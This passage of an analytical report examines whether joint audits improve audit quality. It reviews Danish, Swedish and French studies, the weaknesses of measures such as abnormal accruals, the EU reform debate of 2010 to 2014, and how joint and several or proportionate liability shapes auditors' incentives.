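The study could have missed an effect of the second auditor. Its 2012 version had 582 yearly observations, 150 of them from before the repeal. If the companies in it dropped their second auditor at about the same rate as Danish listed companies in general, about 220 of the observations involved joint audits. About two thirds of these dated from before the change in accounting standards, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the second auditor from that of the standards.

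Garcia-Blandon and colleagues' larger European sample gave a standard error of 0.31% of total assets. If abnormal accruals vary as much in Denmark, the smaller Danish sample would have a standard error of about 0.41%. The Danish study would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.2% of total assets, which is nearly half the average level of abnormal accruals that Garcia-Blandon and colleagues found outside France. If a second auditor reduced abnormal accruals by a fifth, the result would have been statistically significant only about one time in four. The study was probably even less sensitive than this, because Danish companies are mostly smaller than those in the European sample and small companies' accruals tend to vary more.

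Results differed in Sweden, where joint audits were voluntary for most companies. In a 2012 study by Zerni and colleagues, also covered by Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, listed companies with two auditors had lower abnormal accruals and recognised bad news more promptly in their accounts. The study used 1,257 yearly observations. Its results could mean that two auditors do better work when the company has chosen to have both. But companies with strong minority shareholders were more likely to appoint a second auditor, and such shareholders may press for honest accounts in other ways.

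Holm and Thinggaard (2018), in *From joint to single audits*, compared audits by one Big Four firm with joint audits by one or two Big Four firms. They found no difference in abnormal accruals between the single audits and any of the pairings in the year of the repeal and the two years after it. Because the comparison begins in the year of the repeal, the change in accounting standards affects it less than it affects the longer study, but the companies' choice of how many auditors to keep affects it more.

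This test was also less sensitive. If it covered about as many companies as the same researchers' related work, around 116, it would have had roughly 80 observations with joint audits. On the same assumptions as before, it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.7% of total assets or more, and dividing the joint audits into two kinds of pair would make it less sensitive still. It therefore cannot settle whether a large and a small audit firm together are stricter than two large ones, as Lobo and colleagues found for goodwill in France.

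After the repeal, 85% of the companies in Lesage and colleagues' sample had a Big Four firm as their only auditor, so many of those that had employed a large and a small firm presumably dropped the small one. In Deng and colleagues' model, such a company gets better evidence from the large firm alone. An unchanged average could therefore combine gains at these companies with losses at others that had two capable and active auditors.

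Holm and Thinggaard also surveyed the companies' finance directors. Most thought that a single Big Four firm gave the same audit quality as a joint audit with one or two Big Four firms. Finance directors can observe things that accruals do not show, such as how many questions each firm asked and whether the second ever raised a problem that the first had missed. Their answers are some of the better evidence that Danish second auditors often added little. However, finance directors work for the company under audit, and most of the companies had recently dropped an auditor, a decision their finance directors had reason to defend. They may also have found a more demanding auditor tiresome without recognizing that it did a better audit, and they could not judge how many errors both firms had overlooked.

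## Why measures of audit quality leave the question open

Published accounts may look clean because the company made no errors, because its auditors had the errors corrected, or because the auditors missed them. Readers cannot tell which, so researchers compare single and joint audits through proxies: abnormal accruals, auditors' warnings, later corrections, inspection results and fees. These proxies have flaws that can make joint audits look better or worse than they are.

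### Abnormal accruals

The French and Danish studies mostly judged quality by abnormal accruals. A company's accruals are its profit minus the cash its operations bring in. Every company has some for ordinary reasons, such as sales on credit, so researchers have to estimate what would be normal. Velte (2017), in *What do we know about empirical joint audit research?*, says the method is popular because the data are easy to get and the calculation is easy to do.

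The modified Jones model, which Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney published in 1995, is a common version:

TA/A = a(1/A) + b(ΔREV − ΔREC)/A + c(PPE/A) + e

TA stands for total accruals, A for total assets at the start of the year, ΔREV for the rise in revenue, ΔREC for the rise in what customers owe, and PPE for property, plant and equipment. Researchers usually estimate a, b and c from companies in the same industry and year. The remainder, e, is the company's abnormal accruals. Subtracting ΔREC keeps invented credit sales from counting as normal growth. In the 1995 version, researchers subtract ΔREC only when applying the estimates to a company, but many later studies also subtract it when estimating a, b and c.

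Suppose a company has assets of €1,000 million, including €400 million of property and equipment. Its revenue rises by €100 million, and its customers owe it €20 million more than before. It reports a profit of €60 million and takes in €75 million in cash, so its accruals are −€15 million, or −1.5% of assets. If b is 0.05, c is −0.06 and the first term is negligible, normal accruals are 0.05 × 8% − 0.06 × 40%, or −2.0% of assets. Abnormal accruals are therefore +0.5% of assets, which makes €5 million of the profit suspect under the model. The managers may have inflated the profit, or they may have bought extra stock for a new shop.

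Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues note that such models have limited power to detect manipulation. If the models' errors are unrelated to the number of auditors, they don't bias the comparison, but they make a real difference harder to detect. Many studies also compare only the size of abnormal accruals, not their sign, because managers may hide profit as well as inflate it. By this measure, companies with unstable businesses appear to have worse audits. If large, stable companies are more likely to hire a second auditor, the measure makes joint audits look better than they are.

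Ignoring the sign can also make a strict auditor look worse. Suppose a second auditor makes the company in the example write down its goodwill by €30 million. Its cash doesn't change, so abnormal accruals move from +0.5% to −2.5% of assets, five times as far from zero. Unless the researchers remove write-downs first, they will record a worse audit, although Lobo and colleagues treated such write-downs in France as an indication of a better one.

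### Warnings, corrections and inspections

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's warning that a company may not be able to stay in business. It reflects the auditor's own decision more directly than accruals do. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues found in 2013 that no study of joint audits had used these opinions to measure audit quality, mainly because they are rare in the small markets researchers had examined. *Mandated joint audits*, which drew on a large European sample, treats a greater readiness to warn as a sign of quality.

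More warnings do not necessarily mean better judgement. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 troubled companies will fail, and that single auditors warn about 100, including 30 that fail, while joint auditors warn about 140, including 32 that fail. The joint auditors issue 40% more warnings but identify only two more failures. If quality is measured by the number of warnings, an arrangement that makes auditors more nervous but no better informed will look like an improvement.

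Checking warnings against later bankruptcies would help, but the records are often incomplete. *Accountability under pressure*, a Dutch study of 572 bankruptcies between 2012 and 2020, found that only a minority of the organisations had filed an audit opinion in the year before they failed. Warnings may also depend on how sceptical the individual audit partner is. The American Accounting Association's *The Value of Asking Tough Questions* describes a Belgian study that tested this by linking 19,200 yearly observations of distressed companies to 136 partners. If partners do differ in this way, a comparison that includes only a few joint audits may partly reflect who signed them.

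A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is stronger evidence of a failed audit, because the auditors let a definite error through. But a restatement happens only if somebody finds the error and admits it. French joint auditors exchange tasks, so each firm can check work the other did earlier, and joint audits could lead to more restatements simply because they are better at finding old errors. If both firms prefer to keep quiet about accounts they have signed, restatements will undercount the errors.

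At Vivendi Universal, according to Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, Arthur Andersen said nothing about how the company had accounted for a deal involving the broadcaster BSkyB. The smaller joint auditor, Salustro Reydel, disclosed the irregularity with the support of the market authorities. If an objection like this leads to a correction before publication, it does not appear in a count of restatements, whereas a later correction is counted as a failure.

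Restatements are also too rare to be a useful measure in most joint audit studies. If 2% of companies with one auditor restated their accounts each year and a second auditor halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 company-years of data in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if they included every company on the Copenhagen exchange, they would need more than 11 years of data to fill one group.

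Inspectors can examine the auditors' work directly, but they choose risky audits, which in France are often joint. A joint audit also gives them more to criticise. If each firm's file independently has a 20% chance of containing a fault, at least one of the two will contain one 36% of the time. Joint auditors are also expected to review each other's work, and inspectors can criticise them for not doing so. A simple comparison of inspection findings is therefore likely to make joint audits look worse than they are.

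### What a higher fee pays for

Estimates of the additional cost vary with who gives them. Audit firms told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that a joint audit costs 5% to 20% more, while companies said 20% to 40%, or even 50%. In 2017, IFAC, the global federation of accountancy bodies, compared 110 large French companies with members of Britain's FTSE 100 index and found that audit costs in France were 10% to 28% higher for all but the largest companies.

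Even an exact figure would not show what the money bought. Suppose a single auditor spends 1,000 hours on testing at €100 an hour, and a joint audit of the same company costs €120,000. The extra €20,000 could have several causes.

| Explanation | Hours of testing | Hours of coordination and cross-review | Charge for risk | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single auditor | 1,000 | 0 | €0 | €100,000 |
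| More testing | 1,200 | 0 | €0 | €120,000 |
| Coordination | 1,000 | 200 | €0 | €120,000 |
| Risk from the partner's mistakes | 1,000 | 0 | €20,000 | €120,000 |
| Less testing, with coordination and risk | 800 | 200 | €20,000 | €120,000 |

A researcher who measures effort by fees would infer that each of these joint audits involves 20% more work, but in the last one the two firms do 20% less testing than a single auditor.

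The audit firms attributed the higher cost mainly to coordinating with each other and to tasks that both firms perform, such as reading each other's files and meeting the client. H3C expects the relative cost to be lower at large companies, because a single firm's bigger team would also have to coordinate.

Legal risk may also contribute. *Audit fees in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026) compared 349 French companies with 48 Moroccan ones from 2014 to 2023. Fees were consistently higher in France, where investors have stronger legal protection. Both groups had two auditors, so the number of auditors doesn't explain the gap. The risk of legal claims could explain it, but so could higher French wages.

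Weak competition could raise audit fees even if auditors do no extra work and bear no extra risk. On 13 January 2026, the French competition authority made unannounced visits to companies it suspected of anticompetitive practices in the audit sector (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026). The suspicion does not prove that fees were inflated, but it is a reason not to assume that fees follow costs.

Fees can also understate effort. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues point out that auditors do not always bill clients for additional work. If joint auditors do not bill for a thorough cross-review, their fees will make them look less diligent than they are.

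### Swedish companies that chose two auditors

Most Swedish companies may choose between one auditor and two, so researchers can compare companies under the same law. Zerni and colleagues found lower abnormal accruals at listed companies with joint audits. They also found that private companies with joint audits had better credit ratings and a lower predicted risk of insolvency.

Companies that hire a second auditor may have been more careful to begin with. Suppose half of all boards are strict and half are lax, and abnormal accruals average 2% of assets under strict boards and 3% under lax ones, however many auditors they have. If 30% of strict boards and 10% of lax boards choose two auditors, abnormal accruals will average 2.25% of assets at companies with two auditors and 2.56% at the rest. The average is 12% lower at companies with two auditors even though the second auditor has no effect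 on accruals.

Zerni and colleagues used propensity score matching to try to remove such differences among private companies. They estimated how likely each company was to choose two auditors, based on its recorded characteristics, and then compared each company that had two with a similar one that had a single Big Four auditor. The companies with joint audits still did better.

Matching helps only with characteristics that appear in the data. If two companies have the same size and debts but the jointly audited one has a stricter board, the board's effect will look like an effect of the second auditor. There were too few listed companies to match, so their results rely on ordinary statistical adjustment. One test of how promptly listed companies recognised bad news found no statistically significant difference between joint audits and audits by a single Big Four firm.

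The credit ratings are a weak measure of audit quality. The rating company also considers late payments, the board and the owners, so a healthy company can get a good rating even if its auditors are careless. Academic experts whom Dijkgraaf and colleagues consulted suggested that a company with sound accounts might hire two auditors to advertise the fact. In that case, the second auditor would not have caused the good accounts.

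Some Swedish companies get a second auditor without their managers choosing to have one. For example, the financial supervisor can appoint an additional auditor to a bank or an insurer. But if it does so mainly when it suspects trouble, a study of these companies could make having two auditors look harmful even if it isn't.

### An experiment with 47 auditors

Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding who works under which arrangement. Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander (2019), in *Who's Watching?*, assigned 47 senior auditors and partners to a joint audit, an internal review or no review. In this Dutch experiment, participants in the joint audit were the least sceptical about a company's survival. If the type of review made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the joint audit and internal review groups would appear about one time in 25 (p = 0.04).

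The groups had only about 16 members each, so a few unusual answers could have affected the results. Fourteen of the 47 participants also wrongly answered questions that checked whether they had taken in the conditions of the experiment. Among the other 33, the average score was 3.14 in the joint audit, 2.11 with no review and 1.23 under internal review, with higher scores meaning less scepticism. The differences between the groups remained statistically significant.

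It is less clear why the groups differed. All three reported similarly strong accountability to their own firm and to outsiders such as regulators, whereas auditors in the joint audit should have felt less accountable if sharing the blame with another firm made them more lenient. The experiment also could not test properly for reduced effort, because some participants thought the question about how many hours they would charge was badly worded.

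More scepticism does not necessarily mean better judgement, and the experiment did not measure how many errors the auditors found. In practice, joint auditors may work under both kinds of review. Deloitte, which audited the Dutch airline KLM jointly with another firm, told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that each firm had to do its own quality review. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when a company adds a second firm and keeps the first firm's internal review. The participants' employer may also have influenced them, since the Big Four have generally opposed joint audits.

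### How reviewers reached different verdicts

Reviewers disagree about whether joint audits improve audit quality, partly because they counted different things. In 2013, Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues found limited evidence that they do. Velte concluded in 2017 that most studies showed an improvement, while Dijkgraaf and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the vast majority showed no effect.

Velte counted statistically significant results. Of the 11 studies of quality he discussed, eight had positive results and three found no effect. But three of the eight, one from Kuwait and two from France, compared different pairs of auditors and included no companies with a single auditor. A fourth, Ittonen and Trønnes's *Benefits and Costs of Appointing Joint Audit Engagement Partners*, studied audits with two partners in charge, not two firms. Excluding these four leaves four studies with positive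 results and three that found no effect.

The four remaining positive studies vary in strength. One is the Swedish study, another covers small Italian companies, and a third covers only 32 Egyptian companies. The fourth surveyed 35 Austrian and German auditors and found that joint audits produced more agreement, which is not the same as accuracy.

Counting significant results can also hide a real effect. If four studies each had a one-in-four chance of detecting it, as the main Danish study did, on average three would miss it.

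Dijkgraaf and colleagues left out second checks within a single firm. An earlier review by their institute had included these and found more positive results. When studies conflicted, Dijkgraaf and colleagues gave more weight to those in more frequently cited journals, but a journal's citation rate is a poor guide to a study's precision. The journal that published the experiment with 47 auditors scores 4.141 on their scale, while the one that published the main Danish and Swedish studies scores 1.855. They also concluded that joint audits "do not affect" the technical quality of audits, which is a stronger claim than saying that most studies detected no effect.

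Neither of the bodies that paid for these two more sceptical reviews obviously stood to gain from joint audits. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland supported Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, and the Dutch finance ministry commissioned Dijkgraaf and colleagues. IFAC, which represents the profession, called the evidence unclear in its own briefing but still concluded that joint audit is "not a globally applicable policy". It also warned that companies might keep consulting work away from potential auditors, which would threaten firms that sell both services. That is a commercial concern for the largest networks as well as a question of audit quality.

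Much of the material favouring joint audits comes from Mazars, now Forvis Mazars, which gains work when large companies must appoint a second auditor. Mazars' *Joint audit series, Part 3* acknowledges that the studies disagree and have limited significance, then cites the Swedish study as an example of better quality. Mazars' *Joint Audit & quality, a study by Oliver Marnet* promotes a 2021 paper that uses psychological research to argue that joint audits reduce bias. Forvis Mazars' *FAQs on joint audit* cites the study of small Italian companies as confirmation that joint audits improve accounts. The firm's interest does not make these studies wrong, but its pages give a selective picture of the evidence.

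The Big Four have the opposite interest in France, where most of them told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that joint audits lower quality. A partner at PwC France called the idea of a second pair of eyes "somewhat of a myth". Most of the smaller firms said joint audits raise quality. But in South Africa, the two Big Four respondents viewed joint audits favourably. Large banks there must have joint audits, and the Big Four have a larger share of the market in that sector than in others. Auditors know more than researchers about how joint audits work, but their opinions seem to depend partly on which firms get the work.

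Research since these reviews has not filled the gap. *Audit quality in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026) covered 440 companies in France, Morocco and Tunisia from 2014 to 2023 and found no significant difference in quality between most types of auditor pair. The researchers suggest that compulsory joint audits may make quality more uniform, but a measure too crude to detect differences would give the same result. The study also included no companies with a single auditor, so it could not compare joint audits with single ones.

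### A study that could settle the matter

Researchers could plant known errors in realistic accounts and have real audit teams examine them, with some teams drawn from one firm and others from two. They would then know which errors each team missed and how long it had searched. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues proposed running laboratory experiments on free-riding and using audit firms' records of hours, but they did not propose this test.

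The test would have to be large. In the earlier illustration with one flaw, a single monitor misses the flaw 50% of the time, and two monitors who each bear half the loss both miss it 64% of the time. Researchers would need about 190 planted errors per arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. They would need well over 1,000 to detect the improvement to 44% when both monitors bear the full loss. If each set of accounts contained 20 errors, that would mean about 10 sets per arrangement in the first case and more than 50 in the second. Errors in the same accounts are not independent, so the true numbers would be higher.

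Researchers could also vary the penalty for a missed error, so that in some pairs each firm pays the full amount and in others the two split it. This would separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of having less at stake. But a temporary test cannot reproduce the fear of losing a valuable client or the habits of two firms that have worked together for years.

A trial with real companies could include both. The Dutch investors' association VEB told Dijkgraaf and colleagues that a pilot might provide the missing evidence. If a regulator chose at random which companies got a second auditor, strict boards should be about equally common in both groups. The audit firms would have to share their records. Francis, who co-wrote the 2009 study of French auditor pairs, has pointed out that public data identify the partner in charge but not the rest of the team.

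In a study of harmful free-riding, each firm would record its hours on every task and the errors it found before publication. A third firm would then repeat part of each audit to find errors the others had missed. To show harmful free-riding, the study would have to find both that the first auditor worked fewer hours in joint audits and that the third firm found more missed errors after joint audits than after single ones.

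## The European Union debate on compulsory joint audits, 2010 to 2014

The European Commission had no such study when it suggested compulsory joint audits in October 2010. Many banks had revealed huge losses since 2007, although their auditors had given them clean reports for the same years. The Commission responded with a Green Paper, *Audit Policy* (2010), to invite comments before proposing a law. The paper discussed auditors' duties, independence and supervision, but it brought up joint audits in the chapter on market concentration.

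### What a second auditor was for

The Big Four collected more than 90% of the audit fees of listed companies in most member states. Some lenders required borrowers to use one of them. The Commission suggested that large companies appoint a consortium of auditors that included at least one "non-systemic" firm, meaning one small enough that its collapse would not disrupt the market.

This would reduce the dominance of the Big Four and give smaller firms experience with large clients. It would also limit the disruption if one of the Big Four collapsed, as Arthur Andersen had in 2002, because the other member of the consortium could carry on with the audit. The Commission asked the public whether such consortia would make the market more dynamic and let smaller firms in, but not whether they would find more errors.

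Free-riding matters even for these market aims, because a small firm that leaves the work to its partner gains little experience and could not take over in an emergency. In 2009 PwC received 91% of the fees for auditing the tyre maker Michelin and its subsidiaries, and a small firm, Corévise, received 9%, although they shared the fees for the parent company equally. Corévise would have struggled to take over the audit of the worldwide group at short notice.

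Audit quality became more prominent in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2011), which compared the options for a new law. The Commission now argued that each firm would be more sceptical if it knew a competitor would review its work, and that two firms could stand up to a client more easily than one. Companies could also replace their auditors one at a time, as in France.

### Who supported the idea

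The Commission received 688 replies to the Green Paper. Counting them for and against would mean little, because 59% came from the audit profession and more than 200 were identical letters from German auditors.

Mid-sized and small audit firms, which stood to gain work, strongly supported joint audits, provided that one of the two firms came from outside the largest networks. They pointed to France, where a fifth firm competed for the largest audits, and noted that 16 of Denmark's 64 largest listed companies still had two auditors five years after the repeal. One firm said it had won important joint audits in four countries where it would have had little chance of being appointed alone.

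The Big Four, who stood to lose work, predicted coordination problems and worse audits. They also argued that smaller firms might stop trying to grow if the law guaranteed them a share of large audits.

Companies accepted joint audits in principle if the two audit firms had balanced roles, and some thought that two auditors would make collusion with managers harder. Most companies, however, believed that the benefits did not justify the cost. Many investors feared higher fees and diluted responsibility. Academics welcomed joint audits as an option but thought that requiring them would be excessive.

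Public authorities disagreed about using joint audits to reduce concentration in the audit market. The European committees of securities regulators and of insurance supervisors opposed the idea. They warned that a large firm paired with a small one might do all the work, because only the large firm had the staff and the international network.

The Commission's summary of these opinions was more favourable to joint audits than the replies were. Its table describes companies as "not opposed" to a well-balanced joint audit, but doesn't mention that most thought the disadvantages outweighed the advantages, and it leaves out the investors.

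Parliamentarians were cautious about compulsory joint audits. The European Parliament recognised in September 2011 that joint audits could diversify the audit market. In Britain, a House of Lords committee was not convinced that joint audits would produce better accounts, but said that any rule requiring them should include at least one firm from outside the Big Four.

### The evidence each side had

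Estimates of the cost of a second auditor varied. The European Commission estimated that the additional work would raise fees by 5% to 10%, and thought that using a cheaper, smaller firm might offset part of this. Companies expected an increase of 15% to 20%. Danish representatives said that the cost was much higher than 10% but gave no figure. For the average British FTSE 100 company, which paid about £5.5 million for its audit, an increase of 5% to 20% meant an extra £275,000 to £1.1 million a year.

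Research did not settle the matter. A 2009 study by Francis and colleagues had found no fee premium in France, and the study that found a large one appeared in 2015, after the law had passed. André and Schatt, who worked on the 2015 study, wrote that there had been little independent research to support either side.

The Commission's argument that joint audits would increase competition relied on evidence from France, and its figures were inconsistent. It reported that about half of the companies in the CAC 40 share index had one Big Four auditor and one smaller one, and that another 16% had two smaller ones. Smaller firms would then have held about 30 appointments among the 37 French companies in the index, but a footnote in the same document gives the number as 13, of which Mazars held 12. The Big Four also collected 92% of the fees. The French rule may have helped Mazars become a fifth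 large competitor, but it had not opened the largest audits to many other firms. According to a commentator whom the Commission cited, one reason was that the Big Four had bought three French firms in 15 years, each the country's sixth largest at the time.

The Danish repeal supported the opponents' case, and the Commission conceded that the Danish experience was "not very positive". The repeal showed that Danish lawmakers and most companies thought the second auditor not worth the money. But the main studies of Danish accounts before and after the repeal came later, so in 2011 it was still unclear whether audits were as good without one. Denmark had also never required the two firms to share the work, so its experience was a poor guide to a rule that did.

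### Free-riding among the objections

Several objections described free-riding without using the term. Some respondents feared that each firm would review the other's work only superficially. Others thought that a small firm would become a "sub-auditor" that followed the large firm's instructions. The Canadian Public Accountability Board, which oversees auditors, warned that some issues might not be examined by either firm.

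The Commission worried that two Big Four firms would trust each other's reputation too much. It preferred to pair a large firm with a mid-sized one because it expected them to argue more. But it also listed the risk that the smaller firm would depend on the larger one's expertise, so changing the pair might not stop one auditor from relying too much on the other.

The Commission's answer was to follow France and regulate how the firms divided the work. It cited studies that linked an uneven division to worse and more expensive audits. Haak and colleagues later found the opposite in French data. The Commission did not estimate how often any of these problems occurred or how many errors auditors might miss as a result.

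Free-riding also had no visible influence on how the Commission ranked the options. It scored compulsory and voluntary joint audits on whether they would increase the choice of auditors, reduce two kinds of conflict of interest, make national rules more alike and justify their cost. No score covered how thoroughly auditors would check. The two versions received identical marks except on cost-effectiveness, where the voluntary version scored much higher. The equal marks for choice are hard to explain, since few companies might volunteer. The Commission said it preferred the voluntary version because it lacked enough data on costs to justify compulsion.

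### Longer terms instead of compulsion

Earlier in 2011 the Commission had still been planning to make joint audits compulsory. According to Agence Europe's *possible joint auditing and compulsory rotation of auditors in 2015*, the plan covered the ten largest companies on each member state's stock exchange with assets or a market value above €1 billion. One of each company's auditors would normally have needed a market share below 15%. This limit gave some support to the Big Four's argument about growth, because a firm that passed 15% would have lost its protected place.

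The Commission dropped the rule from the proposal it published on 30 November 2011. Agence Europe's *commission scales back its plans* quotes the responsible commissioner, who blamed "strong criticism on the practicalities", notably from countries that had tried joint audits. Those practicalities may have included lax cross-reviews as well as cost and coordination, but the statement does not distinguish between them.

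The proposal instead required companies to change auditors regularly, but let those with joint auditors keep them longer. Article 33 set a maximum of six years for a single auditor and nine for joint auditors, according to *EU Regulation*, an analysis by the German think tank cep. A European Parliament summary adds that these limits could rise to eight and twelve years in exceptional circumstances.

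Rotation was mainly meant to stop auditors from growing too close to their clients, but it also provides a second check. An auditor who knows that another firm will soon take over has a reason to avoid embarrassing errors that the new firm could find. The two firms do not sign the same report, so they do not share the loss if one is wrong, and the first cannot count on the second to catch an error before publication. But the second check may come years too late.

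The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014), dates from 16 April 2014. Article 17 limits an auditor's term to ten years. According to the text on the legal database Better Regulation, member states may set a shorter limit, and an auditor who reaches the maximum may not audit the same company again for four years. Paragraph 4, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, lets member states allow longer terms for companies that hold a public tender or appoint joint auditors.

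| Maximum term | Single auditor | Joint auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 proposal, normal limit | 6 years | 9 years |
| 2011 proposal, exceptional limit | 8 years | 12 years |
| 2014 law, basic limit | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2014 law, if the member state allows it | 20 years, after a public tender | 24 years |

The final law gave companies a smaller reward for joint audits than the proposal did. Under the proposal, a company could normally keep joint auditors 50% longer than a single auditor. Under the final law, it can keep them 20% longer than a company that holds a tender can keep a single auditor, and this advantage applies only in member states that offer extensions for both tenders and joint audits.

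The extension applies if a company has more than one auditor after the first ten years. A company can therefore use a single auditor for a decade and then add a second firm to keep the first. Such a company has little reason to care how much work the second firm does. Paragraph 4 requires a joint report, but it does not set a minimum share of the work for either firm or require one of the firms to come from outside the Big Four. A company could qualify even if the second firm did very little.

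### Few companies volunteered

In *EU Statutory Audit Reform*, a study commissioned by the European Parliament's economic committee, Willekens, Dekeyser and Simac (2019) compared the audit market before and after the new rules, using data for 2013 to 2017 and surveys of audit firms and companies. Joint audits became slightly more common, but only in member states that allowed the longer term for joint auditors. The share of banks and other financial companies with joint audits almost doubled, again only in those states.

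This pattern suggests that the longer term persuaded some companies to appoint a second auditor. But member states chose whether to offer it, and those with an existing interest in joint audits may have been more likely to do so. The data also end soon after the rules took effect in 2016, when many companies had not yet reached the limit on their auditor's term.

The longer terms may also have undermined the aim of reducing the Big Four's dominance. Willekens and colleagues found that the Big Four lost market share in countries that applied rotation strictly, but that their share did not change substantially in countries that applied it more flexibly. If companies mostly used the flexibility to keep a Big Four auditor for longer, strict limits helped smaller firms more than the offer of an extension did. The researchers also found that average audit costs rose modestly after the reform, and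 they could not say whether audit quality had improved.

### Britain considers joint and shared audits

Britain removed the extension when it left the European Union. *The Statutory Auditors and Third Country Auditors (Amendment) (EU Exit) Regulations 2018* (2018), a draft that became law in 2019, deleted paragraph 4 of Article 17 from the British version. The text in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement* keeps the ten-year limit but has no extension for appointing joint auditors.

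In the same year, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority recommended compulsory joint audits for most large companies, with at least one auditor from outside the Big Four. According to Dijkgraaf and colleagues, the authority reasoned, much as the Commission had in 2010, that smaller firms would build up capacity by auditing parts of the largest companies and that quality would improve in the long term. Critics replied that the authority had theoretical arguments for better audits but little evidence, while there was substantial evidence of higher fees.

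The government did not adopt the recommendation. In 2021 it proposed "managed shared audits" for the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized listed companies. A company could have one of the Big Four audit the whole group, but would have to invite a smaller firm to bid for the audits of one or more subsidiaries. The audit regulator expected smaller firms to gain clients and fees this way, and eventually to take on complex audits alone.

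A shared audit makes it clearer than a joint audit which firm failed. The smaller firm answers for the accounts of the subsidiary it audits, and the group auditor answers for the accounts of the whole group. But a shared audit provides less cross-checking, because nobody reviews the group auditor's work. In the earlier illustration, dividing the work into separate halves did not lower the miss rate. A shared audit could therefore help smaller firms grow without increasing the number of errors found.

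In 2018 the Dutch financial markets regulator suggested, among other options, that an independent firm that had taken no part in an audit should review it before the auditor signed. This would provide a second look but give smaller firms much less experience of running a large audit than a joint audit would. In 2020 a Dutch government committee found too little evidence to justify compulsory joint audits and asked for more research.

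## Who pays when both auditors fail: joint and several or proportionate liability

The European, British and Dutch proposals mostly concerned who should do the checking. How the law divides the damages partly determines how much each firm loses when an error gets through. Suppose investors lose 100 because two auditors approved false accounts, and a court finds the first firm 70% at fault and the second 30%. If both firms can pay, they end up paying 70 and 30 under either joint and several or proportionate liability, but the two rules differ when one firm cannot pay.

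Under joint and several liability, the investors may collect the whole 100 from either firm. A firm that pays more than its share then has a right of contribution, a claim on the others at fault for their shares. If the second firm has only 10, the first bears 90 and the investors recover everything. Under proportionate liability, the first firm owes only 70, the second pays its 10, and the investors lose 20.

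Joint and several liability therefore does not put the whole loss on each firm. When both are solvent and contribution applies, their stakes add up to 100, which Holmström's theorem shows is too little. The table below applies these stakes to the earlier example of one flaw and two monitors, assuming that a firm must pay whenever the flaw gets through.

| Situation | Stakes | Flaw missed |
|---|---|---|
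| Both firms can pay, either rule | 70% and 30% | 62% |
| Second firm has only 10, joint and several liability | 90% and 10% | 55% |
| Second firm has only 10, proportionate liability | 70% and 10% | 64% |

Under joint and several liability, the pair does better when the second firm is poor, because one firm with nearly the whole loss at stake searches more than two firms that split it. The first firm also has a reason to care about its partner's finances and conduct. It may insist that the partner buy insurance, or it may read the partner's files more carefully in the cross-review. It may also refuse to work with a small firm, which would defeat the aim of opening the market.

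The choice of rule can matter even if both auditors are rich, because the company is usually at fault too and may be bankrupt. If the court puts 60% of the fault on a company that can't pay and 20% on each auditor, the auditors bear 50 each under joint and several liability, because they cover the company's part, and 20 each under proportionate liability. In the illustration, they miss the flaw 64% of the time under joint and several liability and 83% under proportionate liability.

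When the verdict is uncertain, joint and several liability also increases the amount defendants expect to pay. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz 1998), a survey of the law on parties who cause the same harm, considers a claim of 100 against two solvent defendants, each with an even chance of losing. If the two verdicts are independent, the investors win against at least one defendant 75% of the time and can then collect the full 100. They expect to recover 75, compared with 50 under proportionate liability. If the fault is split 70/30, the firm with the smaller share expects to pay 32.5 instead of 15, and the other 42.5 instead of 35. This gives a small joint auditor more reason to check carefully, but also to avoid large clients.

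Heavier liability can lead a firm with limited assets to take less care. Kornhauser and Revesz describe two firms that dump waste at the same site, one of which has no assets. If the other owes the whole clean-up bill and has only modest assets, it may do better to dump freely and go bankrupt than to take care and pay. It might take care if it owed only its own share. An audit firm could face a similar choice if a claim over one client were already large enough to bankrupt it, since further lapses would cost it little more.

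The same reasoning would apply if a court held both an AI developer and the small private organisation that evaluated its model responsible for a danger they missed. Joint and several liability would leave the developer with almost the whole loss. Under either rule, the evaluator would have little to lose apart from its reputation.

### Paying nothing for due care

In these examples, a firm pays for a missed error however hard it looked, which lawyers call strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Kornhauser and Revesz (1989), in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, compared the efficiency of rules for dividing damages under both kinds of liability and found that a negligence standard can restore the incentive to take care that firms lose when they share damages.

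Suppose the law expects each monitor in the illustration to search at 1/3, the planner's choice, and charges a careless monitor only for the extra loss its carelessness causes. If one monitor meets the standard, it pays nothing. Under joint and several liability, the other must pay for all of the extra loss if it searches less. It weighs that loss against its own search cost, as the planner would, and also chooses 1/3, so the flaw gets through 44% of the time. The two cannot both settle on being careless, because together they would pay more than they saved, and at least one would do better by meeting the standard.

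Proportionate liability is weaker in this analysis, because the careless party pays only for the part of the loss attributed to its own conduct, and nobody pays for the careful party's part. If this halves what the careless party pays in the illustration, one monitor's chance of catching the flaw drops to 1/6 while the other's stays at 1/3, and the flaw gets through 56% of the time.

The difference between the two rules depends on how courts divide the loss. If a court divides it strictly by fault, a careless auditor with a careful partner bears the auditors' entire share under either rule. If it charges the careless auditor half of the whole loss, rather than half of the extra loss, carelessness becomes too expensive in this example even under proportionate liability.

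Strict liability has no such remedy unless the parties pay more than the victim lost. Kornhauser and Revesz cite a 1991 proposal by Miceli and Segerson to charge each party for all the harm it added. The total payments would exceed the damage, as Holmström's theorem requires.

The case for negligence also assumes that investors sue and that courts can tell who was careless. Ewert (2006), in *Study on the Economic Impact of Auditors' Liability Regimes*, written with the consultancy London Economics, points out that if everybody knew auditors met a precise standard, investors would stop suing because they would lose every case. Auditors could then slack without being sued. In the models Ewert reviews, auditors therefore sometimes fall short of the standard and investors sometimes sue.

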